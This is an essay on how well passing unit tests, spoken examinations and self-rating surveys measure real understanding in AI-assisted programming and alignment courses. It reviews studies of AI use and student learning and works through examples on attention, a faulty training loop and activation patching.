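Students on a course about managing AI and machine-learning products at New York University's business school wrote good project reports, but many couldn't explain a single decision in them when their teachers questioned them in class. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, call this gap "too consistent to be nerves" but give no count. They built a voice system that asks students about their own projects, including their choice of data, modelling decisions and evaluation method, and then discusses a case from the course. It examined 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026.

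In the autumn, students averaged 3.39 out of 4 on framing the problem but only 1.94 on designing experiments, where nobody got full marks. The teachers realised that they had spent too little time on A/B testing, which compares two versions of a product by giving each to different users. They spent more time on it in the spring, and the average for designing experiments rose to 2.70. The spring students were a different group and took a slightly different examination, so better teaching may not explain the whole rise. The result matters for research training because designing an experiment is similar to choosing what to run next, the ability that unit tests examine least.

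Three language models graded the transcripts and revised their marks after reading one another's. The course instructor marked more generously but accepted most of the models' lower marks after seeing the evidence the models had cited. This check was informal, and the instructor had already seen the models' reasons, so it can't replace a blind comparison. The system also asks about a description of the project rather than about code.

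Questions may also change how students work. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory course of 96 students at Utah State University. Students could use AI freely but had to explain their code to a teaching assistant in a 15-minute interview every week. The interviews made up 70% of the mark for each assignment. The share of code that students pasted in was 68%, up from 61% the previous year, when the course prohibited AI. Time spent on assignments and scores on the same proctored exams didn't change detectably.

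The interviews may have pushed students to study code they hadn't written, which would explain why more pasting did no visible harm. In the survey, 90% of respondents said the interviews motivated them to understand their code better. But the course also replaced lectures with videos and class exercises, and it had no group that used AI without interviews, so the cause is uncertain.

### Does a poor explanation mean poor understanding?

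Some students understand their code but explain it badly. They may be nervous or writing in a second language. They may also have a skill they can't put into words, much as English speakers say "big red ball" rather than "red big ball" without knowing the rule.

Lehtinen and colleagues noticed the language problem in their own data. Many of the students weren't native English speakers, and one answer was that event listeners "are activated" when the page opens. This could mean that the browser gets them ready, which is right, or that it runs them, which is wrong. Experienced teachers disagree about how to mark answers like this. In *How should we ‘Explain in plain English’?*, Fowler, Chen and Zilles (2021) interviewed eleven researchers who study programming education. About half said they would mark what the student seemed to understand. The others would mark what the student had communicated,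 because guessing at the thought behind the words invites bias. Some marked "Return if y is in list x" wrong, but everyone accepted it with "whether" in place of "if", which makes it clear that the code returns true or false.

Asking questions that need no writing can reduce the language problem. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, used a program to generate multiple-choice questions from each student's code. The 291 engineering students had already taken a Python course, and their exercise was to average a list of rainfall figures, ignoring invalid ones. The questions were easy. For example, students had to identify which of several words were variable names in their program, or from which line the program could jump to its error-handling code. Yet 79 students (27%) got at least one question wrong.

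So trouble with writing can't explain all the failures in the earlier study. Some of the 79 may have been careless or unsure of a term. Students who missed the question about variable names did no worse in the rest of the course than the others, which suggests this question tested vocabulary more than understanding. But those who missed the error-handling question ended the course with fewer points (a median of 4,228, against 5,366).

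Nerves are harder to rule out. In surveys at New York University, 83% of the students who responded in the autumn and 63% in the spring found the spoken AI examination more stressful than a written one. Some of the stress came from the system. In the autumn it interrupted students after five seconds of silence to check whether they were still there, and it used a clone of a professor's voice that students called aggressive. About two-thirds of each group still agreed that the examination had tested their actual understanding. One student said they sometimes had difficulty "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". Typed answers avoid some of this pressure because students can revise them before sending. At Bar-Ilan, students could also choose between Hebrew and English.

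The argument that students may have skills they can't put into words depends on who wrote the code. If a student wrote a correct attention function alone, the function is evidence of skill, and a clumsy explanation shouldn't cancel it. If the code could have come from a published solution or a language model, the function is much weaker evidence, and the explanation may be the only sign of skill the teacher has. A fair examiner can also ask the student to predict what the code will do or make a small change to it, which lets the student use the skill instead of describing it.

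A student can also pass questioning by reciting an explanation they don't understand. Code from a language model often comes with comments that explain each line. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), the instructor therefore removes all comments before students defend their code in person. One standard question is "What did the AI decide that you didn't?"

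Follow-up questions help with both mistakes. In the course described in *Removing the Competition from Introductory Competitive Programming* (2026), staff pick about ten students a week and interview each for 5 to 15 minutes about a program that passed. If an answer is unclear, the interviewer asks a neutral question such as "Why?" or "What happens next?" If staff still can't tell poor understanding from poor communication, they hold another short interview.

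But a follow-up question can give the answer away. Challen and Zilles allow for this in a chat-based exam they tried in a small AI literacy course. Students get full credit for a point if they raise it after a general prompt, partial credit if they need a specific question, and none if they only repeat what the interviewer said. On reviewing the transcripts, the researchers found that the grading needed to be stricter about crediting only the student's own ideas.

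Follow-up questions could make a poor explanation stronger evidence that a student doesn't understand. In the first hypothetical class, 570 of the 770 students who passed understood the exercise. Suppose that 20% of those 570 explain it badly because of language or nerves, and that 75% of the other 200 also fail to explain it. Then 264 students give poor explanations, and 114 of them (43%) understand the exercise. If follow-ups help 76 of those 114 explain it clearly, and help nobody else, 188 students still give poor explanations, and only 38 of them (20%) understand. A good explanation is fairly strong evidence of understanding even without follow-ups, since 456 of the 506 students who give one (90%) understand.

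### Three questions about an attention function

Suppose a student's causal attention function, like the one shown earlier, has passed a shape check and a reference-output comparison. A teacher with ten minutes could remove the comments from the code and ask these questions:

1. A text has three tokens with the values 10, 20 and 60, and all three have the same key. What three numbers does your function return?
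2. Your code fills the masked scores with minus infinity. What would go wrong if it filled them with 0?
3. You want to reuse this function in a model that reads a whole film review and then decides whether it is positive. What would you change, and what would you run to check the change?

The answer to question 1 is 10, 15 and 30. With identical keys, each token gives equal scores to every token it can attend to, so its output is the average of the values up to that point. A student who answers 30, 30 and 30 has forgotten the mask, and one who answers 10, 30 and 90 is adding the values instead of averaging them. Students only have to write three numbers, so fluency and confidence shouldn't matter much.

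For question 2, many students will say that minus infinity stops tokens from seeing later ones. This correctly describes the mask's purpose, but would earn about a 3 at Bar-Ilan. A full answer explains that softmax takes the exponential of each score. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, but the exponential of 0 is 1, so a later token with a score of 0 would still get some weight. If the student gets stuck, the teacher can ask for the two weights when a token's own score and the later token's masked score are both 0. Each weight is a half, when they should be 1 and 0.

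Question 3 has more than one good answer. The model has the whole review and no next word to predict, so most students who understand the mask will remove it. They could check that this worked by changing the last token and seeing whether the first output changes. A student might also keep the mask and base the decision on the last token's output alone, because that token can attend to the whole review. An automated comparison with a single reference answer would reject one of these answers, but a teacher can ask students for their reasons and accept both.

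The questions will lose some value once students know them, especially the second, whose answer is easy to memorise. The first is easy to renew by changing the values or giving one token a different key. Someone studying alone can also use it by writing down a prediction and then running the code to check it.

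## Experiments that measure learning and debugging apart from finished code

Asking students about code that passed can reveal that they don't understand it, but not why. Relying on an AI assistant may have kept them from learning, or students who would have learned little anyway may rely on assistants more. Researchers can test these explanations by randomly assigning people to work with or without help, letting them finish the task, and then measuring what everyone knows without help.

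### Learning a new library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured learning and debugging separately from finished code in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study of 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers. All had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something such as a download.

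The set-up was much like a notebook. Participants had 35 minutes and were given two exercises, with descriptions, starter code and short explanations of the concepts. In one exercise, they wrote a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. In the other, they retrieved records and had to handle missing ones. Half of the participants could also use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked.

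Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered concepts, code reading (saying what code does) and debugging (finding and diagnosing an error). Shen and Tamkin left out code writing so that syntax errors wouldn't affect the scores.

The AI group did better on finished code, with all 26 completing both exercises, compared with 22 of the 26 who worked without AI. But the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the quiz, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. (This is about 15% of the available points, though the paper gives 17%.) The AI group also didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

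The gap was widest on debugging and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin suspect this is because people working without AI met more errors, a median of three compared with one. Some of these errors concerned Trio itself. For example, Python prints a warning if a program calls an asynchronous function and never waits for it, and anyone who fixes that has to learn how Trio schedules its work. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because the researchers didn't control how many errors each participant met.

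Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
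| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The two people in the last row and the four in the first all got their code from the assistant, and a unit test would give both groups the same result. However, these groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious or capable may have asked more questions. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

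The experiment may overstate the harm to someone who takes a course voluntarily, because Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to slow down and learn. But it may understate the harm from newer coding agents, which edit the files themselves and require less of the user than writing a question to a chat assistant. The quiz immediately followed the exercises, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered later.

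In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter instructions. NYU prohibits students from using AI to solve its problems directly, but a lecturer who relies on such a rule alone shouldn't assume that every student who passes the tests did so without AI.

### Higher test scores and weaker recall

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of New South Wales in which first-year students filled in three function stubs in C, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The experiment used unit tests to mark the code. Afterwards, the students answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered them again 48 hours later. The analysis covers 55 students.

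| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

Using the test scores to judge which group had learned more would have given the wrong answer. But some of the questions were about details of the submitted solution, and people naturally remember code they wrote themselves. The recall gap may therefore partly reflect memory of one program rather than a weaker grasp of programming.

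In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant with one of two kinds of AI help. One group had an agent that edited their files. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

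Among students who used the chatbot, those who already knew more about web programming built better games. With the agent, novices' games were as accurate as experts', but the novices still understood their code less well. After Balepur and colleagues accounted for prior knowledge and the type of AI, adding the game's accuracy increased the share of variation in comprehension they could explain only from 40% to 42%.

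Students then had to add features to their game without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, but these students had started from better code. When the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the first version, the agent group did worse, which is consistent with the comprehension results. An instructor who tests understanding by asking for a change should therefore give every student the same correct code to start from.

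### Practice and exams in school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved nearly 1,000 students learning mathematics at a high school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took a closed-book exam with a similar problem for each practice problem.

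The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 that resembled ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Those instructions also included the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The scores in the table, out of 100, come from estimates in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

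| | Practice with help | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores unchanged. The second result has drawn less attention but matters just as much for notebooks, because it shows that even help that does no harm can make a record of successful practice nearly useless as a measure of learning. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

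Bastani and colleagues concluded that students who had used GPT Base did worse mostly because they relied on it to do the work for them, and less because of its mistakes, even though it solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. The most common message students sent it was a request for the answer. A more accurate model wouldn't remove this reliance, and might make it worse by giving students less reason to check its answers.

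The direction of the effect probably carries over to machine-learning notebooks. The programming experiments found an effect in the same direction, and a notebook's published solution, like GPT Base, gives the whole answer to anyone who looks. The figure of 17% probably doesn't carry over, because the participants were teenagers in compulsory lessons whose practice scores counted towards their grades, which gave them a motive to collect answers. They also had no tests to run while they practised.

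### Experiments where AI did no harm, or helped

Other experiments found no significant loss of understanding with AI help. In Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, 275 students worked on a programming task with an AI tutor that gave only hints, with unrestricted ChatGPT, or without AI. AI improved scores on the task but made no significant difference to conceptual understanding. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people read code and answered four questions about it. They got all four right 50% of the time with AI help and 58% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

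These results are more encouraging about students' learning than about how well task scores measure it. In Munich, students with AI learned about as much as the others, but their higher task scores would have suggested that they had learned more.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things, and they spent more of their time reading and less writing. The gains faded for the few who mainly had it write the essay.

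The tests in that experiment covered facts and mechanisms, which students can learn from a good explanation. Programming also takes practice writing and correcting code. The result is therefore a good reason to ask an AI model how attention works, but a weaker reason to let it write the attention function.

Tutors can be designed to preserve that practice. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 people learned programming with an ordinary chatbot, a tutor that withheld complete solutions, or a tutor that also withheld them but included a workbench for running and debugging code. The workbench group improved the most, among both low and high scorers on a pretest. Because everyone had some kind of AI, the study can't show whether any of the three was better than no AI.

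Requiring students to pass more times seems to achieve little by itself. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) had some students keep practising a type of maths problem until they got three right in a row. More students reached three in a row, but the rule alone didn't improve their results on a later test. The most promising results came from combining the rule with an AI tutor, but they were only marginally significant.

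### When anyone can pass

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. GPT-4o could already write both Trio solutions, and current coding agents can write a function like softmax or attention in seconds. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes agents that read a paper, write the implementation, run the experiments and compare the results with the published ones.

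At Bar-Ilan University, where students could use AI, nearly every student examined had scored at least 90 on the automated tests. Those scores reflect students working with AI rather than AI alone, but courses mark that combined work. Sarne and colleagues cite surveys in which 94% of British undergraduates said in 2026 that they used AI to help with assessed work, up from 88% a year earlier.

When AI helps students pass the tests, correct code is weaker evidence that they understand it. In the first hypothetical class described earlier, a pass raised the probability of understanding from 60% to 74%. If AI let everyone in that class pass, the probability would stay at 60% after a pass.

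The experiments suggest that relying on AI may also change the 60% share of students who understand the exercise. Suppose that all 1,000 students pass by relying on AI, but only 500 come to understand the exercise. The pass rate rises from 77% to 100%, while the share of passing students who understand falls from 74% to 50%. An instructor who looked only at the pass rate would think that the course had improved.

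Beginners find it hard to learn from reading AI-written code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), Zi, Li and colleagues showed 32 students in an introductory course short AI-written functions, some of them wrong, and asked what each would return for given inputs. The students succeeded in 32.5% of the tasks. One obstacle was automation bias, the tendency to assume that what a machine produces is right. More advanced students have trouble with larger programs. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 18 pairs on a software engineering course built whole applications with AI agents, and most of the students said they couldn't explain the code to a colleague or change it without the agent.

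### Finding faults in code that passed

A failed test in a notebook usually shows which function contains the error, which spares the student much of the debugging. Without the test, the student would have to notice the problem, think of possible causes and find a way to tell them apart. A student can therefore pass every exercise in a notebook without having practised any of these steps.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured one part of debugging separately from writing code. Its 35 participants, who ranged from students to professional developers, each wrote one short Java method alone and another with an AI chatbot. For a third problem, they only read the description. The researchers ran a thorough set of tests on each solution and sent it back if it failed, so everyone began the next stage with code that had passed.

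The researchers then planted small bugs in the code, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition, and asked participants to find them. Each person searched the method they had written themselves, the one they had produced with AI, and a ready-made solution to the third problem.

| | Own code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
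| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Marked lines that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Memory explains much of the advantage of having written the code. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code produced with AI. Five also thought they had known where to look because of mistakes they had made while programming, which fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation for the Trio results. Ten admitted they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one of them described this approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

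The results on unseen code best show how well people debug without such memories. These participants could all write a working method, yet they missed a third of the faults in somebody else's. Programming skill did help, with each step up on a five-point self-rating scale associated with 37% less time per fault found. Years of professional experience didn't help, and were associated with slightly slower searching. So the ability to write code and the ability to find faults in it overlap, but one is not a reliable measure of the other.

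Even this task was easier than most real debugging, because participants knew that the code contained faults and each fault was a single small change. They couldn't run any code, so the experiment measured only how well people spot faults by reading.

In machine learning, people often have to track down faults by experiment, because a faulty training run can finish without any error message. A mistake in Trio may trigger a warning that names the problem, whereas a mistake in a training loop often just produces a model that performs worse than it should. People have to know roughly what a healthy run looks like to suspect that anything is wrong.

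### A training loop made of correct parts

Suppose a student has written a model and a loss function, and both have passed their tests. The student now puts them together with one of PyTorch's own optimisers, the component that updates the weights:

```python
for x, y in batches:
    loss = loss_fn(model(x), y)
    loss.backward()      # work out the gradients
    optimizer.step()     # update the weights
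```

A gradient measures how the loss would change if a weight changed slightly, and the optimiser uses it to decide which way to move the weight. The loop lacks one line, `optimizer.zero_grad()`, which resets the gradients. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the stored one instead of replacing it, which is useful for combining several small batches into one update. Without the reset, every update uses the sum of all the gradients since training began.

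A model with a single weight, w, is enough to show what happens. The weight starts at 0 and should be 10, and the loss is (w − 10)²/2, so the gradient is w − 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update subtracts a tenth of the stored gradient from w.

The gradient starts at −10, so both the correct loop and the faulty one move w to 1. The gradient there is −9. The correct loop uses only this new gradient and moves w to 1.9, while the faulty loop adds it to the first, gets −19, and moves w to 2.9.

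| Updates | Weight, correct loop | Loss, correct loop | Weight, faulty loop | Loss, faulty loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 40.5 | 1 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 32.8 | 2.9 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 19.9 | 49.4 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 48.7 |

After four updates, the faulty loop looks far better than the correct one. But by then the stored gradient is large and still negative, so the weight rises past 10 to about 20, then returns to roughly where it began.

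It will go on like this for ever. Write e for the error, w − 10, and η for the learning rate. The correct loop multiplies the error by 1 − η at every update, so the error shrinks towards zero. In the faulty loop,

eₜ₊₁ − eₜ = −η (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ)

Subtracting the same equation for the previous update leaves

eₜ₊₁ = (2 − η) eₜ − eₜ₋₁

For any learning rate between 0 and 4, the solutions of this equation are waves that neither grow nor shrink. At a rate of 0.1, each wave lasts about 20 updates. The loss never becomes infinite or NaN, so nothing crashes.

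Tests of the separate functions can't detect the fault, because the functions are correct. A test that ran the loop for one update and compared the weight with a reference would also pass, because there is no old gradient to add yet. If a check stopped once the loss had fallen by 95%, the faulty loop would pass after 4 updates and the correct one after 15. The memorisation check described earlier would detect the fault if it required the loss to stay near zero.

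In a real network, different combinations of weights swing at different speeds, so the student sees only a bumpy loss curve. A learning rate that is too high is the obvious explanation, because it also makes the loss jump about. The student can test this by cutting the rate to 0.01, which would make the swings die away if the rate were the cause. In the one-weight model, the swings stay almost the same size and only slow down, to about 63 updates each, so the cause must be something else.

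The student might check the gradient next. They can set the learning rate to 0 so that the weight doesn't change, run the loop on the same batch three times, and print the gradient after each call to `backward`. The gradient should be −10 every time, but the faulty loop prints −10, −20 and −30. An instructor could turn this check into a unit test for the loop in a few lines, but students given that test would miss the practice of devising it themselves.

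A student who pastes the loop into a current AI model will very likely learn within seconds which line is missing, because the mistake is well known. Adding the line fixes the run, but the student may be no better prepared for the next bumpy curve. The Trio participants who repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code got the lowest quiz scores.

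## What alignment programmes measure, and the choice of experiments

None of the experiments described so far took place on an alignment programme. The published evidence of learning on these programmes comes mostly from surveys. ARENA surveyed all 26 people who completed its eighth round, in May and June 2026, before the first day and again on the last. Participants rated their skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). Their average confidence in building a toy one-layer transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2. Their confidence in building a DQN agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, rose from 3.3 to 7.9.

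Participants probably learned something from five weeks of full-time study. But a confidence rating is less direct evidence of skill than passing a unit test, which at least shows that some working code existed.

### What the programmes report

Confidence rose more on ARENA's questions about single tasks than on its questions about whole subjects. Confidence in reinforcement learning in general rose from 3.0 to 6.0, well below the 7.9 for the DQN agent. People who have just built one agent have good reason to think they could build another, and they may also have noticed how much of the subject the week didn't cover.

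The transformer question has a ceiling effect. At the end, 16 of the 26 participants rated themselves 10, and the other ten averaged about 8. Some of the 16 could perhaps write the model in an empty file, while others might need the notebook open, but the ratings don't show this difference.

ARENA asked about the DQN agent in earlier rounds too. The last column is participants' rating of how much they enjoyed the programme.

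| Round | Participants | DQN, before | DQN, after | Gain | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | 28 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 9.3 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 27 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| ARENA 7.0 | 29 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 26 | 3.3 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 8.8 |

The table can't show which round taught the subject best. The eighth round had the largest gain and the seventh the smallest, but the seventh started at 6.1 and could gain at most 3.9 points. It gained 82% of the points available to it, compared with 69% for the eighth. ARENA also noticed that some people in the seventh round already knew reinforcement learning well.

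The reports on ARENA's sixth, seventh and eighth rounds contain no test pass rates and no results from a final skills test. ARENA describes its admission coding test as Leetcode-style, meaning short general programming puzzles, so repeating it on the last day wouldn't measure much of what the course teaches.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time course in Sydney and Melbourne, used ARENA's material in 2025. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, participants rated each week how confident they were that they could explain the previous week's key concepts to a newcomer, and they were moderately to very confident. These ratings come closer to measuring understanding, but TARA doesn't report asking anyone to give the explanation, and many of the Finnish students whose code passed couldn't give one. TARA doesn't report a skills test either. To complete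 the course, participants had to attend 10 of the 14 sessions and present a project.

After ARENA's second round in 2023, staff members O'Rourke and McDougall wrote in *ARENA 2.0* that they wanted to measure success on the open-ended exercises by something other than self-reports. Three years later, ARENA's published results still come mainly from surveys.

Pass rates from ARENA would be hard to interpret even if it published them, because participants get so much help from partners and teaching assistants. An algorithm uses their daily feedback to pair them with people they work well with. Most participants in the eighth round liked pair programming, though it divided opinion more than any other part of the programme. At TARA, some participants felt that mismatched skill levels held them back. The report on ARENA's eighth round doesn't mention how often participants read solutions or had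 AI write their code, but it lists working with coding agents among the topics participants most often asked ARENA to add.

Job offers are harder evidence than ratings, but it is difficult to know how much the course contributed to them. Six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety by the end of the eighth round, but all six had their offers before the round began.

### How well people rate themselves

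People's ratings of their own abilities correlate only loosely with their performance. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined nearly two dozen meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29, so self-ratings account for about 8% of the variation in performance. The correlation was higher for specific abilities than for broad ones, and for familiar or simple tasks. Krizan told Iowa State University (2014) that specific criteria give people better insight because they leave less room to interpret what the ability means. By this standard, ARENA's question about a DQN agent is better than its question about reinforcement learning in general.

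Language learners rate themselves more accurately. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* found a correlation of 0.466 across 67 studies, which leaves 78% of the variation unexplained. The type of criteria and training in self-assessment both affected the correlation.

These figures come from comparing people with one another, whereas ARENA mostly wants to know how much a group has improved, which self-ratings may measure better. In *The retrospective pre-post*, students on an education programme rated themselves and took a 22-question test, before and after. The median test score rose from 13 to 18, and self-ratings rose too. But the change in a student's self-rating was almost unrelated to the change in their score (the correlation was −0.02). So the rise in ARENA's averages is reasonable evidence that the group learned something,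 but a participant who went from 3 to 8 didn't necessarily learn more than one who went from 5 to 7.

That study also included two decoy questions, on which students should have reported no change. They reported 29 changes when they rated themselves before and after, but only 11 when they gave both ratings at the end. ARENA could add a decoy, such as a technique the course doesn't cover. If students' confidence in the decoy also rose by two points, some of the other gains would probably reflect a general rise in confidence.

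Participants in the sixth round pointed out a different problem, which would make the gains look too small. As they learned more, they realised how little they had known at the start. Someone might rate their knowledge of interpretability 5 before the course and 6 after, but looking back, call their starting point a 2. The survey would record a gain of 1 where the participant now sees a gain of 4. Psychologists call this a response shift. One remedy is to have people re-rate their starting point at the end, but Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) warn that putting this rating next to their current one on the same form may bias both.

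In its seventh round, ARENA acknowledged that self-assessment is an imperfect measure and began asking participants how accurate their first ratings had been. It did this to allow for the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves most. Roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves and got it right. In the eighth round, most thought they had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated themselves. But these answers are self-ratings too, and participants can't report a mistake they still haven't noticed.

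The pattern itself is well supported. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis, found that the bottom quarter of performers overestimated themselves by 37 percentile points on average and the top quarter underestimated themselves by 20. Much of this may be noise, though. Estimates and performance had a correlation of 0.32, and guesses that inaccurate would by themselves produce errors of roughly 26 points in each direction, because people at the bottom have little room to guess too low and those at the top have little room to guess too high. If everyone also overrated themselves by about 9 points, the bottom quarter would overestimate by 35 points and the top quarter would underestimate by 17, close to what the studies found.

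Self-ratings may also reflect how much participants enjoyed the course. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (2010), a meta-analysis of education and workplace training, found that self-assessments correlated more strongly with motivation and satisfaction than with learning. In the table above, the two rounds that participants enjoyed most also have the two highest final DQN ratings. Four rounds are too few to establish a link, and people may enjoy a course more because they learn a lot from it. A survey can't show whether high ratings reflect enjoyment or learning, but a short practical test could. For example, ARENA could give each participant an empty file and an hour to write the one-layer transformer on the last day.

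### A patching function that passes

That test still wouldn't measure how a student chooses which experiment to run next. Any tested exercise fixes the question, the method and the right answer in advance, so passing can't show whether the student would have chosen them.

A good example is patching, a common technique in interpretability (the study of how a network's internal workings produce its output). The researcher runs a model on one prompt and saves the numbers that one component produces. They then run the model on a second prompt, replacing that component's numbers with the saved ones. If the model's output changes, the component holds information that differs between the prompts and affects the answer.

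Suppose a student has written a function that does this, and its output matches a reference solution on every input tried. The student wants to know why a model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Presumably something in the model tracks which name has appeared twice. To find it, the student has to make at least three decisions that the function can't automate.

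One choice is the comparison prompt. The student could use an unrelated sentence, such as "The weather in the mountains is usually", or change only the repeated name to get "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "John". The table gives invented scores for the two names. Component A responds to the repeated name, and component B raises the score of any name whenever the sentence needs one. Each patched run uses numbers saved from the original prompt.

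| Run | Mary | John | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Unrelated prompt | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unrelated prompt, B patched | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Matched prompt | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| Matched prompt, B patched | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| Matched prompt, A patched | 13 | 14 | −1 |

Patching B raises Mary's score from 2 to 8 with the unrelated prompt, and the student may conclude that B identifies Mary. With the matched prompt, the patch doesn't change the score, because both sentences need a name at that point and B was already active.

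The student also has to choose a metric. If they look only at the word the model predicts, A seems not to matter, since the model still prefers John after the patch. The difference between the two scores is more sensitive. A common way to report it is

recovery = (patched − comparison) / (original − comparison)

which for A gives (−1 + 3) / (3 + 3), or a third. Using the difference would also have prevented the mistake about B, because B raises both names equally.

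The third decision is the control. In the original sentence, John is both the repeated name and the second person mentioned. Component A might record "John is repeated" or "the second name is repeated", and either would push the matched prompt towards Mary. The student can separate these explanations by saving A's numbers from a sentence with the names in the other order: "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". If A records the name, patching should again move the difference from −3 to about −1. If A records the position, the difference should stay at −3, because the first name is the repeated one in both the new sentence and the matched prompt. The student should also patch some other components to check whether almost any change moves the scores by that much.

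The function works correctly in every row of the table, so a student who compares Mary with the weather would get the same pass as one who thinks of reversing the names.

Exercise writers have usually made these decisions already. While replicating a paper for ARENA, the person who wrote much of its material found many variants of path patching, a more selective form of the technique, and picked the simplest for the first exercise. This is sensible, since beginners who face every decision at once may not finish anything. But it means that students didn't practise choosing between the variants, as the exercise writer did.

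Machine-learning courses also make other decisions like this for students. In the discussion under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, its author says participants mostly use the training settings they are given, because they have no time to search for better ones or learn to tell when the settings are the problem.

### Puzzles and projects

Some exercises return part of the choice to the student. Transformer Circuits, a site for interpretability research, has students write the weights of attention heads by hand so that the heads carry out a given task, such as attending to the previous token. The task is fixed but the answer isn't. For example, one can rotate the query and key weights by any rotation R without changing which tokens the head attends to, because

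(R·W_Q)ᵀ(R·W_K) = W_Qᵀ·Rᵀ·R·W_K = W_Qᵀ·W_K

A test that compared each weight with the reference solution would reject most correct answers, because applying the same rotation to W_Q and W_K changes the weights but not the product W_Qᵀ·W_K. A test that compared this product would accept all of the rotated versions.

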